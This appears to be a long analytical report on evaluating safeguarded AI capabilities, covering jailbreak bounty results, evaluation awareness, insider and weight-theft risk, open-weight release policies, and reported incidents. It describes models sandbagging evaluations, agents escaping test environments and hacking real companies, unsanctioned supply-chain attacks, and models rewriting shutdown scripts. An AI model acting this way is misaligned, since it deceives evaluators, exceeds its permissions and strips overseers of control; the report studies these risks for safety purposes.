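Two findings from later in 2026 make this limit more pressing. OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors and found that the model could underperform on evaluations without detection. The model was acting under instruction, so this is not evidence that it does so unprompted. Models also increasingly recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures from tools that read a model's internal activity. Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and let this affect a choice in 43% of its behavioural test transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little idea of how the behaviour changed, or by how much. Without that information, evaluators can't tell in which direction a test may be distorted.

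Evaluators can also compare a model's scores on dangerous tasks with its scores on related harmless ones. If a model designs vaccines very well but fails at the virology behind them, the gap needs an explanation. This check doesn't depend on the model revealing its intentions, and a model would have to do badly across a whole field to defeat it.

### When testing overstates an ability

Elicitation can also overstate what a model could already do, since fine-tuning may teach an ability instead of revealing it. Deeb and Roger's test guards against this when the ability consists of separate facts. For skills, testers can give the same training to a model known to lack the skill. If both models improve equally, the training probably taught the skill.

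Reporting the best result creates a subtler error by overstating the model's score. If ten prompts are equally good and chance varies each score with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of the ten will on average be about 4.6 points above the true level. A tester can remove this bias by using half of the questions to choose the prompt and the other half to measure the score.

A helpful-only version may also differ from the released model in ways unrelated to refusal. FAR.AI's tests on open models showed that removing refusals by fine-tuning can damage knowledge. Expert testers of Mythos 5.1 complained of wrong doses, guesses presented as results and a lack of new ideas, and Anthropic thinks these faults may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version they used. If so, the test understated the released model's ability. A helpful-only snapshot could also be better than the released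 model at some tasks, in which case the test would overstate the released model's ability.

Developers can check for such differences by running every version on harmless tasks that none of them refuses. With the invented model from earlier, the results might look like this:

| Version | Hazardous biology | Harmless biology |
|---|---|---|
| Released weights, gates on | 9 | 81 |
| Released weights, gates off | 72 | 84 |
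| Helpful-only | 74 | 79 |

The helpful-only version scores five points lower than the released weights on harmless biology, so its 74 on the hazardous test may be a few points too low. Publishing the last column takes one extra test run and lets readers judge whether the score is too low.

### Reporting the uncertainty

Evaluators also need to report a range with each score. On one of AISI's simulated networks, Mythos 5 completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 83%. Changes to the test can matter as much as chance. Opus 5 outscored Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 on Anthropic's old version of the Virology Capabilities Test, but Mythos 5 led by 0.59 to 0.55 after Anthropic updated the test in 2026.

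Expert opinions vary even more. Three chemistry experts rated, on a scale from 0 to 4, how much Mythos 5.1 helped them plan an attack. Two compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third found it a very weak assistant and gave it 0. An average would hide how heavily the result depended on who was asking. When the question is what the model *can* do, the two high ratings should count for more.

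A useful report states which snapshot the testers used, which gates and refusals they removed, what tools and budget they allowed, and whether they tried fine-tuning. It should also give the results of failed attempts.

### The comparison with defeat devices

Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised when they were in a laboratory emissions test and ran more cleanly there than on the road. Regulators call such a component a defeat device. Ferrara extends the term to AI systems and requires three elements:

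1. Some feature of the input separates tests from ordinary use.
2. The system's behaviour changes with that feature, and neither the system nor its operator declares this.
3. The change makes the system look better on the test's stated criterion than it does in ordinary use.

A model that sandbags fits the definition because it recognises a capability test and secretly does worse, and the low score helps it win approval for release. A gate that the developer openly declares does not fit, and Ferrara explicitly excludes honest safety filters. Such a gate responds to a hazardous topic no matter who raises it, and it works the same way in a test as in ordinary use.

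The comparison to a defeat device is apt when a developer treats evaluators differently from customers. A company would turn an ordinary gate into a defeat device if it tightened its filter for the testers' accounts or loosened it once they had left. Submitting a different model from the one it releases would also count. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in a public ranking of chat models, where it briefly came second, but released another version to the public. Ferrara counts this as a case.

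A developer can disclose a gate in a document and still hide it from users. Fable 5 has a gate against work on building frontier AI models, and the launch version of the *System Card* said that users would not see it. Two days later Anthropic changed the gate, which now passes requests to an older model, as Fable's other gates do. The original design probably falls outside Ferrara's definition because Anthropic had disclosed it. Still, a researcher who measured Fable's skill at AI development without having read the card could have recorded too low a score without knowing that the gate was the cause.

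Sandbagging and gating also differ in what tests can reveal. Researchers from West Virginia University exposed Volkswagen by measuring emissions on the road, where anyone with the right equipment could detect the excess. Ferrara proposes a similar method for AI, which varies the features that might reveal a test and looks for sudden changes in behaviour. This could catch a sandbagging model, because such a model has to use its ability somewhere. It would not measure the capability behind a working gate, because the public never sees the ungated model.

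### What outside evaluators can conclude from the gated product

Outside evaluators who have only the gated product can still learn something if they can see which answers the gate blocked. On a test of 100 questions, let c be the number of correct answers and b the number of blocked ones. If the gate leaves the other answers alone, then

c ≤ score without the gate ≤ c + b

because at best the model would have answered every blocked question correctly. Suppose the gate on the invented model blocks 80 questions, and the model gets 9 of the remaining 20 right. Its ungated score then lies between 9 and 89, which says nothing useful about a threshold of 60. If the gate had blocked only 30 questions, the ungated score could not have been above 39 with the same prompts and tools. Better elicitation could still raise it.

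The method fails when evaluators can't tell which answers the gate has affected. A steering gate may change an answer without marking it. A gate that passes the request to an older model returns a fluent answer, and an evaluator who misses the switch will attribute that answer to the model being tested. Anthropic's apps tell the user when this happens, and its API blocks the request and gives a reason unless the developer has opted in to a fallback. Even so, the blogger paddo reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) that in July many users thought Fable 5 had become less intelligent. An outside benchmarking group took about a day to show that the weights were the same and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

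Outsiders can test a model on harmless tasks that need skills similar to the dangerous ones, which a well-aimed gate should let through. In practice, gates also trigger on some harmless tasks. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and paddo attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards triggering on unrelated tasks. The gap is small enough that such tests are still a rough guide to general ability, but they are much less reliable for estimating a specific dangerous skill.

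When outsiders test the gate itself, a failed attack might mean only that the model could not do the task. Anthropic therefore chose tasks that its older models could usually complete without the gate, so that a failure pointed to the gate or to refusal training.

External evaluators need the developer's cooperation to measure hidden ability properly. Anthropic gives some of them model versions with refusal training, without it, or both. Evaluators are also limited by how long they have access and how early the version is. AISI had three working days with an early snapshot of Opus 4.6, which is enough for automated tests but hardly enough for a serious attempt at elicitation. An outside team with such limited access can confidently report any ability it finds, but if it finds none, it should report how long it looked and which version it tested.

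## Closed weights and the people who could get past the gate

Most people who might misuse a closed model have less access than an outside evaluator. They have an account, and everything they type goes through the gate. A few people have more access. Some customers use the model with fewer filters, some staff can run it with none, and someone might one day steal the weights. The gate protects against each of these people to a different degree.

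| Actor | Does the gate stand in the way? | Who could switch it off? | What other measure carries the weight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Yes | The developer | Very little else is needed |
| Skilled and persistent user | Yes, for hours or longer | The developer; the user has to find a way around it | Monitoring, account bans and quick repairs |
| Customer exempted from some filters | Only the remaining filters do | The developer already has | Vetting, and checks on how the customer uses the model |
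| Customer who can fine-tune | Yes, if the developer keeps it running around the tuned model | The developer, though the customer may train away refusals | Screening of customers and their training data |
| Insider | Often not | The insider or a colleague | Access controls, logging and staff vetting |
| Thief of the weights | No | Nobody needs to | Security of the weights |
| Model acting against its developer's wishes | Only if the gate also covers the model's own actions | The developer, or possibly a model with access to the safeguards | Containment, narrow permissions and monitoring |

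### Ordinary users

Ordinary users notice the gate mainly when it blocks something harmless. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5 into four groups. Its classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", such as turning a software flaw into a working attack. They are meant to allow benign work such as debugging. The fourth group, low-risk dual use, includes scanning public systems. Anthropic doesn't consider it very worrying but still blocks much of it as a "safety margin", so that fewer dangerous requests get through. The margin is wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

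The boundary also depends on other companies' products, because Anthropic wants to stop Fable only from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find.

A gate that blocked every request would fully protect the public but make the model useless. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. It also separates requests the API blocked from those the model declined. Someone who stole the weights would bypass the API's block but would still have to remove the model's refusals, which takes few resources.

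### Anthropic's tests with paid attackers

To find out how Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers would hold up against skilled and persistent users, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered rewards of up to $15,000. Participants were given ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a field. Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because a novice would need correct answers at many steps and could not check them, so one leaked answer would be of little use.

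The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give, and nobody got more than six in similar detail to that model's. One report looked like a success at first, but it depended on an installation mistake that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. Testing the classifier by itself would not have revealed this mistake.

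The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version and tested it with automated attacks. It refused more than 95% of the jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The classifiers raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and running costs by 23.7%. The thousands of hours of human testing were therefore done on a different system from the one with the low refusal rate. Anthropic's later summary of the first generation also mentions a bug-bounty programme in which someone did find a universal jailbreak.

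Cunningham and colleagues ran similar tests on four designs, this time with eight questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic | Running cost (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
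| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that sees the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The last design is Constitutional Classifiers++, which Anthropic built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on it, and the one serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find. Nobody found an attack that got the model to answer all eight questions, whereas attackers had found four such attacks against the first design, after an average of 27 hours each. According to Anthropic, the new system adds about 1% to the cost of running a model.

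The savings are beyond doubt, but the gain in strength is less certain. If the new system had been only as strong as the first design, the testers would have expected about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Anthropic also changed the questions and the rewards between rounds. The new refusal rate of 0.05% is far below the 0.38% of 2025, but a later version of the old design had already come down to 0.073%.

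Experts outside the bounty programme were stronger attackers than the paid testers. They found universal jailbreaks for the third design, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. The table lists no comparable attack on the fourth design.

A successful jailbreak doesn't always recover the whole ability. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, using two kinds of jailbreak that disguise the request and the answer. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. Since guessing gives 25%, the model kept about 15% of its advantage over guessing with the first jailbreak and about half with the second. A user who gets past the invented gate may therefore reach much less than 72. Cunningham and colleagues don't find this very reassuring, because the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could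 find jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less.

### What independent testers found

Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute are some of the most skilled attackers to have reported results. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 states that they had found universal jailbreaks for every system they had tested. These jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

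AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for biological misuse on one system. On another, released six months later, they needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new jailbreak, about 40 times the effort. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer. It also cautions that it measured whether the model complied, not whether the answers were correct or a novice could use them.

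The seven hours apply only to one of the best-defended subjects on a well-defended system. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) puts the time needed to get past safeguards at about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Some filters cover only one subject, so a developer that has measured how well its gate works for biology knows little about how well it works for fraud or computer crime. More capable models were not noticeably harder to break in a public attack competition, where general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance across systems (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes most of the difference to how much work the company puts into its defences.

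More recent results are similarly uneven. The Decoder reports that in 2026 AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. It worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including long tasks for AI agents. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. In February 2026, AISI had also announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate the search, hours of expert labour will become a poor measure of how hard a gate is to defeat.

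FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that cost in money, as the amount an attacker would have to pay to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. This is compatible with AISI's record of breaking everything, because whether a gate holds can depend on the testing team's budget. The result also provides the price that the third view needs for C with API access.

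For the newest models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a safeguard breaks within one jailbreak attempt. On chemical weapons, it was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, both from November 2026. At 1.4%, fifty independent attempts would give roughly even odds of at least one success, but a developer can notice fifty suspicious requests from the same account and close it. So monitoring matters more than the per-attempt rate when someone keeps trying.

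### Customers with special access

Some customers don't have to defeat the gate because the developer has removed part of it for them. A company would do this, Anthropic explains, because security professionals do much of what attackers do, including breaking into systems. Their work is legitimate because of who does it and with whose permission, and a classifier given only the conversation can't reliably check either. Anthropic therefore expects to keep blocking such work on Fable 5 until it has better controls for limiting access to "known good actors".

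A customer with such an exemption pays to use the gated ability, so for that customer it is plainly present. Protection then depends on vetting the customer and later checking what they did. Anyone who controls the account can also use the exemption, so a stolen password could be more useful to an attacker than a clever jailbreak.

Customers who can fine-tune are harder to classify. They never hold the weights, but they can change the copy that the developer runs for them. The experiments on open models suggest that a few dozen examples could remove that copy's refusals. A separate classifier would still screen the answers if the developer keeps it in place. A probe may be less reliable, because it was trained on the original model's activations and fine-tuning can shift them. AISI warns that fine-tuning services, and interfaces without certain safeguards, may add weaknesses that are hard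 to fix. To test what these customers could do, the developer needs to fine-tune a copy through its own service and then attack that copy, rather than rely on a gates-on test of the standard product.

### Insiders and thieves

Companies often use their models internally for weeks or months before the public sees them. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, note that Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it, and OpenAI used GPT-4 for about six months. Staff may also have access to helpful-only versions, which developers need for the gates-off tests that evaluators recommend. Careful testing therefore creates some of the access that a malicious employee would want.

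Delaney and colleagues divide insider risk into means, motive and opportunity, and suggest evidence for each:

- For means, developers should report how much the internal model adds to what public models offer, its scores on dangerous-capability tests, and how well it resists jailbreaks.
- For motive, they should report how they vet staff and how often staff break security rules.
- For opportunity, they should report how many people have each level of access, and how the company logs and limits what those people do.

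Here the gate limits only means, and only for employees who have to use the guarded version. For someone with a helpful-only copy, the hypothetical model scores 74, and the company has to rely on limiting motive and opportunity. Delaney and colleagues propose that companies give regulators these details in a confidential annex, because a public account of the defences could guide the next insider.

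Gated capabilities can be considerable. In AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), both models solved a test set in a simulated company network where nobody had planted a way in. AISI had disabled the cybersecurity safeguards and notes that the results don't reflect public deployment, but they are a much better guide to the capabilities an insider or a thief would have.

Someone who steals the weights can fine-tune away the refusals and run the model at scale, and the developer can no longer monitor requests, close the account or repair the gate. Delaney and colleagues doubt that outsiders would find an unreleased model easier to steal than a released one. They worry more about an employee who takes a copy, perhaps working with a foreign government or a criminal group. The thief still needs suitable hardware, which rules out many individuals but few governments. Even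 if Anthropic reduced the breach rate in the table to zero, a stolen copy would be just as dangerous.

### A model that acts against its developer's wishes

The model itself can also use a gated ability without a malicious user. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts how, during cybersecurity tests in 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. During a routine AISI test, agents also took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI later investigated why Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software or services the target relies on.

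A gate can help here if it checks what the model does as well as what users ask. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports tests run with the model's cyber classifiers switched off. The classifiers are designed to block unsanctioned activity, and the testers wanted to see what the model would attempt without them. GPT-6 Astra carried out a range of attacks that nobody had asked for, and did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Another language model simulated the whole scenario, so nobody was actually attacked.

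That precaution is important for every gates-off test. An evaluator who turns off the classifiers to measure a model's hacking ability also removes one of the barriers between the model and other people's computers. The isolated environment then has to contain the model without the gate, and the incidents show that such environments can fail. The problem is greater inside a company, where, as Delaney and colleagues note, internal models often have access to safety tests, security controls and even model weights. A model with enough of this access might be able to change the settings of its own gate.

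### Grading a jailbreak

By the end of 2025, AISI had broken the safeguards of every system it had tested, so that result alone doesn't help anyone choose between them. The software industry faced a similar problem with security flaws and adopted the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates each flaw from 0 to 10. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 10 November 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a similar rating for AI. It grades a jailbreak by the capability it gives an attacker, its scope, and how easy it is to deploy.

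Anthropic had published a draft scale for cybersecurity in the summer, shortly after it brought Fable 5 back from a brief suspension over export controls. The draft is a separate document from the Forum's proposal, but it covers similar ground and shows how such a rating can work. Assessors score a jailbreak on four points:

1. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
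2. Breadth is the number of different tasks or targets it works on.
3. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
4. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The sum determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the level is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Assessors may raise the level, for example when the developer has no quick fix, but they may not lower it.

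One of the two teams that attacked the invented gate got 40 points' worth of answers past it in a week, and the other got 65 in three months. A pass-or-fail test would count both as breaking the gate. On a graded scale, the first result would probably score lower for capability gain, and both would score low for discoverability until someone published the method. Publication would raise the level even though the gate and the weights had not changed. A rating therefore describes one known failure on one date. A gate with no rated failures may be strong or may have had few attackers, so developers should publish the hours of testing next to the ratings.

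Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available at the time. Its example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw before anyone else could find it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would not help attackers today, because every scanner detects the flaw. This approach is sensible for a single flaw, but it could understate the danger if several companies release models that can all do the same dangerous thing. A jailbreak of any one model would add little to what the others already provide, so every jailbreak would get a lower rating even though the public had become less safe.

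Adding the scores also hides some differences. Suppose one jailbreak scores 4, 1, 1 and 0 on the four points, and another scores 1, 2, 2 and 1. Both add up to 6, but the first gives expert-level help to the few people who know about it, while the second gives modest help to many. A developer deciding what to repair first would want to see all four scores.

A shared scale could still improve how companies handle jailbreaks, because developers and the people who report jailbreaks could at least argue about a particular score. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave and his co-authors complain that developers dispute how severe a finding is, set their own deadlines for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which reports such findings and so has an interest in the matter.

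### Can a closed developer treat the ability as absent?

The developer of a closed model might argue that the ability is absent in practice, because nobody outside the company can access the weights and the gate stops harmful requests. This is nearly true for ordinary users. It may also be true for persistent amateurs on the best-defended systems, since specialists needed seven hours to get past the gate, and a developer that finds a jailbreak can repair it.

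The argument is already weaker for skilled users, who may have access to the whole ability after seven hours, or one working day. It fails for exempted customers because the gate is deliberately lifted for them. For customers who can fine-tune the model, it depends on tests that the developer may not have run.

Someone who steals the weights or has insider access can bypass the gate entirely. The gate's strength has no bearing on how the model would score in a thief's hands, so evidence that the gate is strong can't support a claim about that score. The developer may be right that its security makes theft very unlikely, but that depends on locks, logs and staff, and no capability evaluation can confirm it. Reporting the capability as "absent" would also weaken the case for paying for that security.

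AISI makes a more modest case for strong gates. It expects safeguards to create an "adaptation buffer", the time between defenders learning of a dangerous ability and attackers being able to use it. It doesn't expect them to prevent all misuse, because models with a given ability become cheaper to develop over time. Defenders can use the buffer to patch software or strengthen public health measures, but only if the developer has told them the ability exists.

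## Open weights, where the gate does not travel with the model

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run the model on their own computers instead of through the developer's server. The developer can't monitor what those people ask for, close their accounts or fix jailbreaks in their copies, because all of these depend on the server.

### Why the gate stays behind

Someone who downloads an open model gets files of numbers and a description of how to arrange them into a network. The classifiers that screen the developer's own app are separate models running on the developer's machines, so the download does not include them.

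A developer could publish a steering gate together with the weights, since w, b, τ, α and v fit in a small file. But the gate only works if the program that runs the model applies it at the right layer, and anyone with the weights can use a program that skips this step. A published gate therefore helps a business that wants to offer the model safely to its customers, but it doesn't prevent others from using the gated capability.

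The size of the largest open models gives some protection. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model fills the memory of 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few people own that much hardware, but many could rent it for a day. Others can use a company that hosts open models, and each host decides which filters to run.

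Publication is also permanent. If someone finds a new way to bring out a dangerous ability, the developer can publish a safer version, but the old copies will keep working. According to The Decoder, AISI warns that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". In the invented example, the score of 9 applies only to the developer's own app once the model is published. Every actor in the table moves to at least 72, and to 78 if they can do modest fine-tuning.

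### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025, when it published the weights of a model called gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, describe how the company first tried to make the model as dangerous as it could. They call the method malicious fine-tuning, and they applied it in two fields:

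- For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning, with access to a web browser.
- For cybersecurity, they trained it to work as an agent in a coding environment and solve capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles set in deliberately vulnerable systems.

They then compared the resulting models with closed and open ones. The main closed comparison was OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed below its "High" capability level in both fields. The maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3. Compared with other open models, it might slightly increase the biological capability available, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

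This test goes further than switching off the filters or using a helpful-only model. It estimates K for someone who has the weights and the skills of a leading AI company, which is more than most attackers have. Browser access also matters, because a model that lacks hazardous facts can often use them once it finds them in a paper.

The argument for release has two steps:

best score found for gpt-oss < score of o3 < "High" threshold

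The first step could fail later, because the score on the left is only the best that OpenAI's researchers achieved in 2025, and anyone with a copy of the model can apply the methods of 2027 to it. The second step depends on OpenAI having classified o3 correctly. If OpenAI had discovered that o3 was more dangerous than it thought, it could have strengthened the gates around o3, but it could not have recalled gpt-oss.

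Open models have improved a good deal since then. According to The Decoder, AISI put them four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025. But Kimi K3 performed "significantly below" the latest frontier models at hacking in a joint assessment by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). TechInformed reports that K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai. On 41 tasks involving flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Chrome, K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20.

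The agencies switched off the system-level safeguards of the American closed models for this comparison. With those safeguards on, K3 might have looked like one of the most dangerous models in the test, simply because its own safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to write exploits or carry out offensive operations.

K3 could still do harm even though it scores lower than the best closed models. In its own tests, the security company Irregular found K3 considerably more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long hacking sessions. K3 kept track of the attack and recovered from failed approaches, although some of its research into software flaws never led to a verified result. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, one of the company's tests.

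A closed model's gate might also slow the spread of an ability to open models, whose weights it doesn't protect. Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, accused Moonshot of distillation, meaning training K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable. According to The Decoder, K3's weak cyber results fit the allegation. If the allegation is true, Fable's gate could help explain those results, because it routes many hacking requests to an older model and so keeps Fable's own answers to them out of other developers' training data. This explanation is a guess based on a disputed claim.

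### DeepSeek's policy on which weights to publish

OpenAI's study informed a decision about one model. On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek, a Chinese company that has published the weights of its main models for years, set out a general policy. Its 12-page summary covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company must approve hosted use and downloadable weights separately, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). A model that is safe enough for the app therefore does not automatically qualify to have its weights published.

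The most detailed account comes from the journalist Cheng Qian: 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, lists three questions that DeepSeek's evaluators have to answer in order:

1. What can the model do?
2. Does it tend to do it?
3. Can the safeguards available in the chosen channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level?

DeepSeek considers a gate only at the third question, so it would not count the gate twice. For downloadable weights it does not consider the gate at all, because that channel has no server to run it on. DeepSeek must therefore test every candidate for open release without its service-level safeguards. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) adds that the company classifies a model separately in each risk area, so a model with mediocre overall scores can still face the strictest rules in an area such as biology.

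| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open model, but below the leading models available only through controlled channels | A red-line analysis; safeguards, preferably ones that still work after release; a test without guardrails; consideration of a staged release; approval by an ethics committee |
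| L3 | At or above those leading models | A red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and the committee's approval |

DeepSeek takes its red lines, the limits on risk that it will not cross, from a framework by the consultancy Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The framework defines them by the setting in which people use a model, the source of the threat, and the abilities that would enable the harm.

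Suppose the strongest open model scores 65 on the invented biology test and the best closed model scores 80. The invented model scores 72 when tested without guardrails, so it belongs in L2. If DeepSeek had used the gated score of 9 instead, it would have wrongly placed the model in L1 and could have published it after an ordinary assessment.

Unlike a fixed threshold of 60, the tiers shift as other developers release open models. If a competitor publishes an open model that scores 75, the hypothetical model drops into L1 even though its weights haven't changed. One careless release by another developer would therefore relax DeepSeek's own rule. The policy partly addresses this by requiring risk estimates to record a model's cumulative contribution to the danger as well as its marginal one, but it is hard to say how much the cumulative figure would count in a decision.

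The test without guardrails may also understate what a determined downloader could get from the model. Cheng distinguishes the safety that DeepSeek trains into a model from the external guardrails it adds to the service, and the test switches off only the guardrails. To measure what a downloader could get, DeepSeek would also have to remove the trained refusals and probably fine-tune the model for the dangerous task as OpenAI did.

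The safety margin at L3 is the most demanding condition on paper and the hardest for outsiders to check. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers and does not commit to publishing its full analysis. Each model card must confirm that the company evaluated the model and explain why the company released it. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, the ethics committee must have at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts but does not have to. ChinaTechNews also reports that DeepSeek requires separate teams to evaluate and release models, which should help if the company enforces the separation.

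The technology desk of the Chinese news portal Phoenix reports that when the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability (凤凰网科技, *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线*, 2026). A better gate would not be enough, because people who download the weights would never encounter it. Removing the ability could be enough, but most methods for doing this after training have proved easy to reverse, so DeepSeek would need to attack the altered model to see whether the ability can be restored before relying on its removal.

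The policy's status is uncertain. On December 4, the Chinese news site Guancha noticed that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website. Its report, 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), is based on copies that other people had saved and gives no reason for the removal. ChinaTechNews published an article a day later that presented the policy as DeepSeek's current position and did not mention the removal. DeepSeek may have withdrawn the policy or taken the file down to correct it. Until the company explains, the rules are better evidence of what DeepSeek considered reasonable in December 2026 than of what it will do with its next model.

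### A behaviour that guardrails reduce

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate its open model V4 Pro 0813, and Concordia published the evaluation a week before the policy appeared. Concordia agreed its fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, but Concordia also co-wrote the framework behind DeepSeek's red lines. The testers used the model through an API, both with and without additional guardrails, and compared it with its April predecessor and three other companies' models.

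One result in Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) drew most of the press coverage. The model rewrote its shutdown script in 40% of the relevant cases when tested without guardrails, and in 12% with them. In one run, described in Faisal's *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (2026), the model changed the script to print "shutdown suppressed" and carried on working.

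Unlike the invented 72 and 9, these two figures measure propensity. Editing a short script is easy for any model that can write code, and V4 Pro could do it in every run. The test recorded how often it did, so the 12% rate does not show a smaller ability to resist shutdown than the 40% rate.

Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety organisation, tested a related DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash-1017, without the company's support. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in only 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown. Adding one instruction cannot have removed the model's ability to disable the software.

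| Model | Tester | Condition | Tests in which the model interfered with shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro 0813 | Concordia AI | Without guardrails | 40% |
| V4 Pro 0813 | Concordia AI | With guardrails | 12% |
| V4.1 Flash-1017 | Fangcun AI | Warned that shutdown was imminent | 39% |
| V4.1 Flash-1017 | Fangcun AI | Told to allow shutdown | 2% |

Both teams warn that the models often seemed to recognise the tests. Faisal reports signs of this in 80% of V4 Pro's unguarded shutdown runs. The teams' percentages may therefore be a poor guide to ordinary use, but shutdown resistance is still worrying when a model seems to recognise the test.

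Even without guardrails, someone has to want to misuse an ability before it is misused. A tendency to disable shutdown scripts, however, can harm people who downloaded the model for ordinary work and did not know that DeepSeek's API had been suppressing that tendency. A good instruction might help these users as much as a gate, if Fangcun's 2% figure holds for other tasks.

Concordia found V4 Pro less capable than both the best closed models and the best open ones in all five areas it tested. The model could help people find and exploit software flaws, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on selected tests and might make some dual-use laboratory work easier. Under DeepSeek's later policy, a model less capable than the strongest open one would generally be in L1.

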